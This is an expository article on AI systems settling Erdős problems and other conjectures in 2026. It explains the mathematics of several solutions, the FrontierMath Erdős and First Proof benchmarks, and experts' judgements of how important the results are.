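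*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using chains of divisors. A chain starts at a whole number and moves to a smaller divisor at each step until it reaches 1, as in 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set *A* contains at most one number from the chain. If the steps are random, the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of *A* therefore add up to at most 1.

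Earlier work on primitive sets in effect always divided by the largest prime factor. The new chain can divide the current number *n* by any prime power that goes into it, choosing each power of a prime *p* with probability log *p*/log *n*. From 12, it can divide by 2 or by 4, each with probability log 2/log 12, or by 3, with probability log 3/log 12. These probabilities add to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

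We can picture a flow down these chains in which an amount 1/(*n* log *n*) passes through each number *n*. The amount that arrives at *n* from its multiples almost exactly equals the amount that leaves, and the total that crosses from *x* or above to below *x* is about 1. Everything that passes through *A* must cross this way, and no part of it passes through *A* twice, so *f*(*A*) can't be much more than 1.

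Alexeev and colleagues note that a version of the conjecture adapted to the older method is false by a factor of about 1.78. In hindsight, this helps explain why trying a different method helped. They think people had overlooked the new method since Erdős's 1935 paper.

In the Nature feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that specialists who had tried the problem began by translating it into probability theory. GPT-5.4 Pro instead worked directly with the whole numbers. Tao told Nature that its solution still established an implicit link between numbers and probability, which the May paper makes explicit. Lichtman compared the approach to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

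Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove Erdős 1217, another conjecture from 1966, about infinite chains of numbers in which each divides the next. They proved a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long regarded as a master theorem for the area, and gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods, with GPT-5.4, to answer Erdős 858. Other mathematicians extended the results to polynomials and permutations.

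GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of 1196 and 1217 on its own, while people contributed important steps to the short proof of Lichtman's theorem. The human authors then reviewed and rewrote everything. The argument for Erdős 728 had also settled two more listed problems, but those were closely related to it, whereas the Banks–Martin conjecture already had its own literature.

Litt called the solution to 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier ones. The praise is faint, but Litt is a critic of the hype about AI in mathematics and had no part in the paper. Tao and Lichtman are two of the paper's eight authors, so they had some stake in the method, although the proof Lichtman praised also beat his own record.

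### What Erdős believed about unit distances

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart among *n* points on a plane. This maximum is written *u*(*n*). Points spaced 1 apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

A grid does much better if we count pairs at some longer distance. On a grid with spacing 1, two points are √65 apart if one is 1 across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up, since 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Counting reflections and swaps, each point away from the edge has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 then turns all these distances into 1. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in very many ways, Erdős showed that

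*u*(*n*) ≥ *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for some constant *c* > 0. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, or in symbols that

*u*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for an amount that tends to zero as *n* grows. A disproof had to produce ever larger sets of points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0.

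Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper bound of a constant times *n*^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved the exponent since. Still, most experts seem to have believed Erdős's conjecture. Mathematicians had proved that, in a certain sense, it is true for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof without human help. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had run the literature search of October 2025 and now both worked at OpenAI, checked the proof and asked outside experts to check it too. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Litt and Timothy Gowers, then published a shorter version with their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit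 distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

### A grid in many dimensions

The counterexample generalises Erdős's grid. The main steps here follow Terence Tao's accessible account in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new.

We can treat each grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The squared length of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², which equals (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). Some primes factorise in this number system. For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a number with squared length 65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. With *t* such primes, there are 2ᵗ ways to pick one factor of each, so each point has at least 2ᵗ others at the right distance.

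The grid has to be big enough to hold such long steps. With *t* primes of size about *T*, it needs *n* to be about *T*ᵗ points, and each point has about *n*^(log 2/log *T*) others at the right distance. To make *n* larger, Erdős had to use more primes. There are only so many small primes, so *T* had to grow too, and the gain in the exponent, log 2/log *T*, shrank towards zero.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. If we add √3 to the system, a typical number is *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, with four whole-number coordinates rather than two. The number of coordinates is the degree, *D*. In a larger system, a prime can split into as many as *D* factors, which form *D*/2 pairs, so *t* primes can give 2^(*Dt*/2) ways to pick one factor from each pair. The number of points needed also rises, to about *T*^(*Dt*/2), and each point again has about *n*^(log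 2/log *T*) others at the right distance. But now *n* can grow through *D* alone while *T* stays the same, so the gain in the exponent no longer shrinks.

The numbers in the larger system form a grid in *D* dimensions, but each is also a complex number and so marks a point in the plane. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes these points as a flattened "shadow" of the higher-dimensional grid. No two grid points land on the same spot in the plane, and the shadow looks nothing like a grid.

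The one serious obstacle is that factorisation can fail in larger number systems, so a factor that ought to exist may not correspond to any actual number. Mathematicians sort these missing factors into classes, and the worse the failure, the more classes there are. The proof sorts all the products of factors by class and keeps the largest class. Dividing one member of that class by another gives an actual number, and this produces enough numbers as long as there are far fewer classes than products.

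The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of number systems of increasing degree, in which the number of classes doesn't grow too fast and the same few primes split completely in every system. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of suitable systems. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had later shown how to make chosen primes split completely all the way up such a tower. The version by Alon and colleagues needs only one prime, 101.

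Tao compares this with Erdős's construction and with a simpler one that people later found using Mythos, an Anthropic model. The simpler one uses only square roots of primes and avoids the towers.

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree | Unit distances, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, 1946 | Grows | Fixed | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) |
| Mythos, 2026 | Grows | Grows | *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) |
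| OpenAI, 2026 | Fixed | Grows | *n*^(1 + *c*) |

Will Sawin, one of the nine commentators, explains why people had missed the idea of increasing the number system's degree. The natural first experiment is to choose one larger number system and keep adding primes, as Erdős did. Every choice of system gives essentially Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that higher degrees would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another commentator, had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number systems of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "very scary" because it is hard to keep track of all the quantities that change, and the approach often fails.

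The model was more persistent. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the paper, read the model's recorded reasoning and found that it had spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample. It tried a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

### How many points it takes

The first exponents were barely above 1, with the shortened proof giving 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) tightened every step of the argument and raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. According to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the record, people on online forums raised it to 1.0358 within days, some with help from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Sawin also showed that this way of using number fields can't raise the exponent past 1.243, so it can't reach the upper bound of 4/3.

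Even at 1.014, the improvement appears only for enormous sets. Tao notes that the constant *c* in Erdős's bound can be as close as we like to log 2, or about 0.693. A rough comparison of the two formulas then shows Sawin's sets overtaking the grid at log log *n* ≈ 49, when *n* has around 10²¹ digits. (The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.) The new construction is therefore no help for any set of points that a computer could store, but it still disproves the conjecture, because Erdős had asked what happens as *n* tends to infinity.

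### Sums and products

By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had used number systems of growing degree against another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture, which he published in 1976. The conjecture is that for any finite set of *n* numbers, either the sums of pairs of members or their products must take at least *n*^(2 − o(1)) different values, which is nearly as many as possible. For example, the numbers from 1 to *n* have only 2*n* − 1 different sums but many more products, while the powers 2, 4, 8, …, 2ⁿ have only 2*n* − 1 different products but about *n*²/2 sums.

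Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most *n*^(2 − *c*), for a fixed *c* > 0. Their sketch of an explicit version gives *c* ≈ 0.00000087. The sets combine the two examples above. Each member is an integer of the number system, taken from a limited range, multiplied by a unit, which is an integer whose reciprocal is also an integer of the system. On the ordinary number line, such a combination reduces the counts by only a logarithmic factor, but in a system of high degree the reductions multiply.

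In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), Bloom illustrates the principle with an easier question. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences. Lists of *d* numbers from the set have 26ᵈ sums and 25ᵈ differences, so the number of sums is the number of differences raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power is the same for every *d*. For unit distances and for sums and products, the hard part is fitting a high-dimensional set back into the plane or the number line, which the number systems make possible.

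People did nearly all the work on this second disproof. Bloom and colleagues write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try, and that they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board and took one short lemma from it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) found this credible because AI companies would have boasted about any larger contribution.

The disproof leaves open the case Erdős cared about most, whole numbers. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) showed in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that constructions of this type can't give a counterexample within any one fixed number system. A counterexample in the whole numbers, if one exists, would need a different idea.

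High-degree number systems turned up in other problems too. Pohoata (2026), in *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem*, used them to settle how far *n* points in a square, each with a line through it, can all stay from one another's lines. The answer is roughly *n*^(−2/3), while previous constructions had reached only about *n*^(−0.81). This is a looser reuse, since Pohoata says the number systems play a very different part in the proof. The paper names the Elekes–Rónyai problem, from the same general area, as a third case in which mathematicians used them the way OpenAI's model had.

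Interest in the original problem rose as well. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) made public an unfinished attempt, mostly from 2015 to 2021, to lower the exponent 4/3 in that bound. Renewed interest is weaker evidence of importance than a new theorem, because publicity alone can draw people to a problem.

### What the experts went by

Some of the evidence that experts cited was available before AI solved the two problems, and some only afterwards.

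| Evidence | Erdős 1196 | Unit distance conjecture | Available beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Published partial results, the best being 1.399 | Decades of work by leading mathematicians | Yes |
| Interest in the question | A small specialist literature | A $500 prize and a place in textbooks and lectures | Yes |
| Surprising method | Random division by prime powers | Number systems of growing degree | No |
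| Reuse by others | Erdős 858, polynomials, permutations | Sums and products | No |

There was exceptionally strong evidence that the unit distance problem mattered before it was solved. A 2005 book of research problems calls it possibly the best known problem in combinatorial geometry. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist who heard Erdős mention it in several lectures, believes that everyone working in the field had thought about it. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later $500. On 16 April 2026, Bloom included it in a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which he wrote in response to people who had concluded from AI's easier successes that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

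Decades of failed attempts don't show how hard the conjecture was to disprove, though. Bloom thinks most people had tried to prove it, because Erdős was so sure it was true. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never thought to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believes that the group behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had started looking a month earlier and spent as long on it as they spent reading the model's. But she adds that without the model's proof, they would have had no particular reason to try.

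The method surprised geometers more than number theorists, who already knew its main ingredients. Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. She would forgive a human author who had never come across it, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs. OpenAI mentions a collection of Erdős problems in its announcement but doesn't give the number of problems.

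Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He thinks a few hints would take an expert most of the way to this counterexample, such as to look for a counterexample and to try number systems of increasing degree. He guesses that the list would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to Erdős's related problem about distinct distances, which introduced new tools that solved many further problems.

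Bloom has a similar reservation. He asks of any AI proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem, and here his answer is "a moderated yes". The counterexample showed that number theory is much more relevant to such geometric questions than people had suspected, but it contained none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

Gowers still wrote that if a human had submitted the proof to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's most selective journals, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI proof had come close. Gowers admits that he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, but Tsimerman, who does, would have accepted it for any journal. (Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining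 OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine.) A few months earlier, Google DeepMind's experts had judged that none of Aletheia's four new answers deserved a paper of its own.

Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of what might come next. He had known little about the history of the problem, so the problem's fame can't fully explain his reaction.

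There was much less reason to expect Erdős 1196 to matter. Earlier partial results showed that a few specialists wanted the answer, but Tao and Lichtman were struck by the method, which nobody could have judged before seeing the proof. In April 2026, a mathematician listing the most important open Erdős problems would have had good reason to include the unit distance conjecture, as Bloom did, and could easily have left out 1196.

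## FrontierMath Erdős: choosing important problems in advance

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult still open on his site. AI systems get a fixed budget to prove or disprove each one. Bloom chose the conjectures before Epoch tested any models on them, so nobody could decide that a problem was important because an AI had just solved it.

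The benchmark was also a response to complaints about missing information. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) wrote that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled tests. AI companies often failed to disclose how many attempts they had made, how much computing power and human help they had used, or how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody was systematically comparing models on the same problems.

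### How Bloom chose the conjectures

Bloom started from the 652 problems then open on his site. A problem qualified only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, whichever way it resolved the problem. He had no target number of problems and set no upper limit on difficulty. The list includes the $5,000 conjecture about arithmetic progressions, the happy ending problem, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, and the sum-product conjecture for whole numbers.

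Where an entry on the site contained several possible questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This removed many of the easy readings that Aletheia had tended to answer. He also tried to make the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Another problem has two parts, so the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems.

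Bloom admits that his selection is heavily biased towards topics that he and Erdős both liked. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 5, 7, in which every pair has a different sum. He says one new insight could conceivably settle all seven, though that would surprise him. He also expects that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would produce a different list. Epoch AI consulted an editorial board of mathematicians for a related benchmark of open problems, described in its *About FrontierMath*. For FrontierMath Erdős it relied on Bloom, and argued that even a coarse sorting by one expert was much better than treating all Erdős problems alike.

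The timing of the selection introduced another bias. By August 2026 companies and hobbyists had been running AI systems on the open list for most of a year, and any problem those systems could easily solve was probably no longer on it. Bloom chose from what remained, so older models were likely to do badly.

### The rules of the test

In some earlier benchmarks of open problems, the solution was an object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems need a proof of a general statement instead. FrontierMath Erdős therefore requires a proof in Lean of either the conjecture or its negation.

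Contributors to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures had already written 50 of the 68 statements in Lean. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. Epoch warned at launch that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly the required statement. The check is designed to catch cheating, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

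Writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library. A model that found the same disproof under the benchmark's rules would probably have run out of money before submitting it, so a low score is weaker evidence of poor mathematical ability than it seems.

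### Two out of 68, then five, then seventeen

Epoch first tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but Epoch didn't count it. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the correct prices, the disproof cost $405.

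The expected cost of a solution at this success rate is roughly $10,000. Epoch then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and brought the number of solved problems to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
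| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many lines a graph can have | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. Epoch ran it at least twice on 56 of the 63 conjectures it never settled, for a total of 172 attempts. Repeated attempts evidently helped with a few problems of medium difficulty and made no difference to most of the others.

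Epoch concluded in September that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were real but still fairly uncommon, a conclusion that was soon out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. The 17 include solutions found outside Epoch, without its limits on money and time, so they are not a benchmark score. Still, a quarter of Bloom's hardest and most interesting problems were solved less than three months after he chose them.

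### Erdős's "first serious problem"

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

The set 3, 5, 6, 7 has 16 subsets, including the empty one, and their sums are all different. The first *n* powers of 2, 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, also have this property, since their subsets produce every sum from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 exactly once. The problem is how small the largest member, *N*, of such a set can be when the set has *n* members. The powers of 2 give *N* = 2ⁿ/2, which is 8 when *n* = 4, so the set 3, 5, 6, 7 does slightly better. Tom Bohman had found large sets with *N* at most about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed *c* > 0 such that *N* is at least *c* × 2ⁿ for every such set.

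The 2ⁿ sums are all different whole numbers, and none is larger than *nN*, so *N* must be at least about 2ⁿ/*n*. In the 1950s, Erdős and Leo Moser improved this bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*. The improvement is possible because the sum of a random selection typically differs from the average by at most about √*n* × *N*/2. Most of the sums therefore lie in a range of length about √*n* × *N*, which must be long enough to hold that many different whole numbers.

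GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture. For any ε > 0, there are sets with *N* at most ε × 2ⁿ, so no constant *c* works. The proof constructs larger and larger square matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. Other properties of these matrices make it possible to turn them into sets whose subsets all have different sums.

While trying to understand the proof, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and found this more natural. If two selections have the same sum, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of the set's members, each multiplied by −1, 0 or 1, that adds up to zero. All the whole-number combinations that add up to zero form a lattice, and the set has the required property if this lattice contains no point, other than the origin, whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. Smaller numbers in the set make the lattice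 denser, so the question becomes how dense a lattice can be while avoiding those points.

In its present form, the disproof does not show how large *n* has to be for a particular ε, though Adamczewski and Bloom think more work could fix this. Erdős and Moser's lower bound still stands, so the smallest possible *N* is known only to lie between 2ⁿ/√*n* and 2ⁿ, up to constants.

### A short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture

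Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph contains every tree with *k* points if its points have more than *k* − 2 neighbours on average. The number *k* − 2 can't be lowered. In a graph made of separate groups of *k* − 1 points, with all the points in each group joined to one another, every point has *k* − 2 neighbours, but no group has room for a tree with *k* points.

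The conjecture is easy to prove with twice as many neighbours. If one repeatedly deletes points with at most *k* − 2 neighbours, part of the graph must survive, because it has too many lines for these deletions to remove them all. Every remaining point has at least *k* − 1 neighbours, so one can build any tree a point at a time without running out of unused neighbours. Mathematicians had removed the factor of 2 in many special cases but not in general. Fan Chung's collection calls the conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

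GPT-6 Astra's proof puts the points of the graph in a random order and counts the neighbours of the first point. On average, this count equals the average number of neighbours in the graph. The proof shows by induction that for any tree with *k* points, this average is at most *k* − 2 plus an extra term. The extra term counts each neighbour of the first point for which the points listed up to that neighbour already contain a copy of the tree rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, the extra term is zero and the average is at most *k* − 2, so any graph with a higher average must contain the tree.

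Bloom, who wrote the summary, calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It covers the full conjecture, parts of which specialists had been proving for decades.

### Problems 74, 126 and 571

The other three solutions vary a lot in difficulty. Problem 126 is about the number of primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of *n* whole numbers. Erdős and Turán proved in their first joint paper, from 1934, that this number is always at least a constant times log *n*. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √*n*, which grows much faster. Over its four successful attempts it found three apparently different proofs, all elementary and reasonably short, though two of them gave weaker bounds.

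Problem 74 concerns infinite graphs that are close to bipartite, meaning that two colours are almost enough to colour the points so that joined points differ. Suppose one can make any *n* points of the graph bipartite by deleting at most *f*(*n*) lines, where *f*(*n*) grows to infinity very slowly. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that such a graph might need infinitely many colours, however slowly *f* grows. GPT-6 Astra proved that if *f* grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough. Its proof deletes a few lines at a time to remove longer and longer odd loops, until two colours are enough. It then restores the lines in stages, controlling where the third colour goes.

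Problem 571 is about the maximum number of lines a graph with *n* points can have without containing some fixed smaller graph. If the smaller graph is a loop of four points, that maximum is about a constant times *n*^(3/2). Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the exponent for some bipartite smaller graph. Earlier papers had shown this for various families of fractions, and GPT-6 Astra proved it for every fraction in that range. Bloom considers this proof the most difficult of the five, and thinks it will take time to work out how it relates to existing research.

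### First Proof and its referees

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, instead takes its problems from mathematicians' current research, so at least one person needed each answer for their own work. The contributors have already solved the problems but haven't published the solutions, so an AI can't have memorised them.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on ten such problems. Thirty specialists graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave most weight to correctness but also assessed originality, clarity and whether the answer credited earlier work. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

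The referees' reports are more informative than the grades, because any correct and comprehensible answer passed, even if it was unoriginal or badly cited. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band (a strip of paper with its ends joined after a half twist) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. That question had been open for almost 50 years. Schwartz's problem was about a variant made of triangles, to which his theorem did not directly apply. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them even reused the labels from his paper without citing it. The referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of these answers immediately if a human had submitted it.

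Another problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken its contributors four to five weeks. One system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of this answer and the Möbius answers alike.

Results for the third batch came out on 14 October 2026. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), and wrong answers could receive negative scores. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls GPT-6 Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). Only four of GPT-6 Astra's answers had adequate citations. The other three systems solved four, three and none (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). The system that solved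 three declined to answer five.

GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's problems for less than $4 each, while an early version solved 3% of Bloom's with up to $300 each. Some of the difference comes from the rules, since First Proof accepts ordinary prose and let GPT-6 Astra search the web. But First Proof's problems are also much easier. It only accepts problems with a short human solution, which in the third batch meant at most 12 pages. The contributors of one problem in the second batch described their main observation as closer to a nice note than a fundamental breakthrough. The October results support Adamczewski and Bloom's earlier suggestion that First Proof might not be hard enough for current AI systems.

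### Important questions and slight answers

Choosing problems in advance deals well with the flaws that made earlier announcements misleading. The selection can't be skewed towards problems the AI happened to solve. If specialists have published many papers on a question, an overlooked article from 1977 is unlikely to have answered it already. Epoch also reports costs and failures, so readers can see how often a model succeeds.

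Choosing problems in advance is a less reliable way to predict how much mathematicians will learn from a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom expected that any solution would very probably contain important new ideas, but allowed for surprisingly simple ones. Problem 126 may be an example. A model found three short, elementary proofs of much more than Erdős asked for, so the problem was probably easier than its history suggested. The answer is still worth knowing, and a short proof can contain a valuable idea, as the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture might. Bloom's explanations of the five solutions are placeholders until experts study the solutions properly and write full papers.

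An advance list can also miss problems that turn out to matter, as it could easily have missed Erdős 1196. The benchmark gives no credit for some results that mathematicians would value highly. For example, if a model showed that one of Bloom's conjectures implied a famous unsolved one, experts might accept that as the best available answer for now, but the model would score zero. Publishing the list also gives AI companies a new target.

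Neither benchmark tests whether AI can find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems, and quote Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right lemmas is often much harder in his own work than proving them. *First Proof* (2026) describes its project as a test of the final and most clearly specified stage of research. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

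One of their own problems shows how much of the work this can leave out. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a new kind of geometric object, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, and wanted to know whether it could always be shrunk to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty was in the definition. Once they had it, they found a counterexample in only a few hours. ProofCouncil also answered the question correctly, for $44 (*ProofCouncil*, 2026), but it had been given the definition.

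## Named conjectures as company milestones, July to December 2026

Between July and December 2026, AI settled several conjectures that were better known than almost anything on Bloom's list. OpenAI and Anthropic used these results to show what their newest models could do. According to Hindustan Times, the companies had turned difficult mathematics into an unusual form of marketing.

If a problem with a famous name is believed to be unsolved, it probably is, but it is harder to tell from the name what anyone will gain from a solution.

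### Question, answer and proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number larger than 2. The question was important because failed attempts to answer it helped create modern algebraic number theory. The answer was much less important, since hardly any other results depended on it. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed in 1994, was important because its methods connected two areas of mathematics, and mathematicians have used them ever since.

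Even a child can learn something by trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, and then at the differences between those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 give 7, 19, 37, then 12 and 18, and finally 6. He noticed that for *n*th powers the process always ends at *n*!. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when somebody later taught him about them.

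A question is important if working on it leads people to useful ideas. Its answer is important if other things depend on whether it is yes or no, and a proof is important if its methods explain or solve something else. For most of the twentieth century, these three kinds of importance usually occurred together, so mathematicians had little reason to judge them separately.

### The Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions

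In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, one polynomial map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*).

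The Jacobian determinant of a map, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map has an inverse near any given point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, a single polynomial map undoes it everywhere.

Earlier theorems imply that any counterexample must send two different points to the same point. Anyone with algebra software can therefore check a proposed counterexample by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged turns a three-dimensional counterexample into one in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case needs a separate argument.

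The answer also disproved Jacques Dixmier's conjecture about algebras of differential operators in dimension three, because mathematicians had already shown that Dixmier's conjecture would imply Keller's in the same dimension. But a bare counterexample explains much less than a proof usually does. One can verify every line of the calculation without learning why such a map exists or how to find others.

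A conjecture's fame also depends on the audience. The computer scientist Henry Yuen wrote that he hadn't heard of the Jacobian conjecture until AI disproved it. He was much more affected by the results OpenAI published next, which included one of his favourite problems.

### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra. The table simplifies OpenAI's descriptions, as listed in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). The last column shows which problems Alpöge solved again with Fable within 24 hours of starting.

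| Subject | Result | Fable within a day? |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter upper bounds on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space | No |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of codes | No |
| Non-sofic groups | Such groups exist | No |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False | Yes |
| Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent takes more steps than anyone had proved | Yes |
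| Quantum parallel repetition | Chance of winning many games at once falls exponentially | Yes |
| Closest vector problem | Even approximate answers are hard to compute | Yes |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Maximum volume found in every dimension | Yes |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers (Erdős 183) | They grow faster than exponentially | No |
| Extremal numbers of graphs (Erdős 146 and 180) | Both problems resolved | No |

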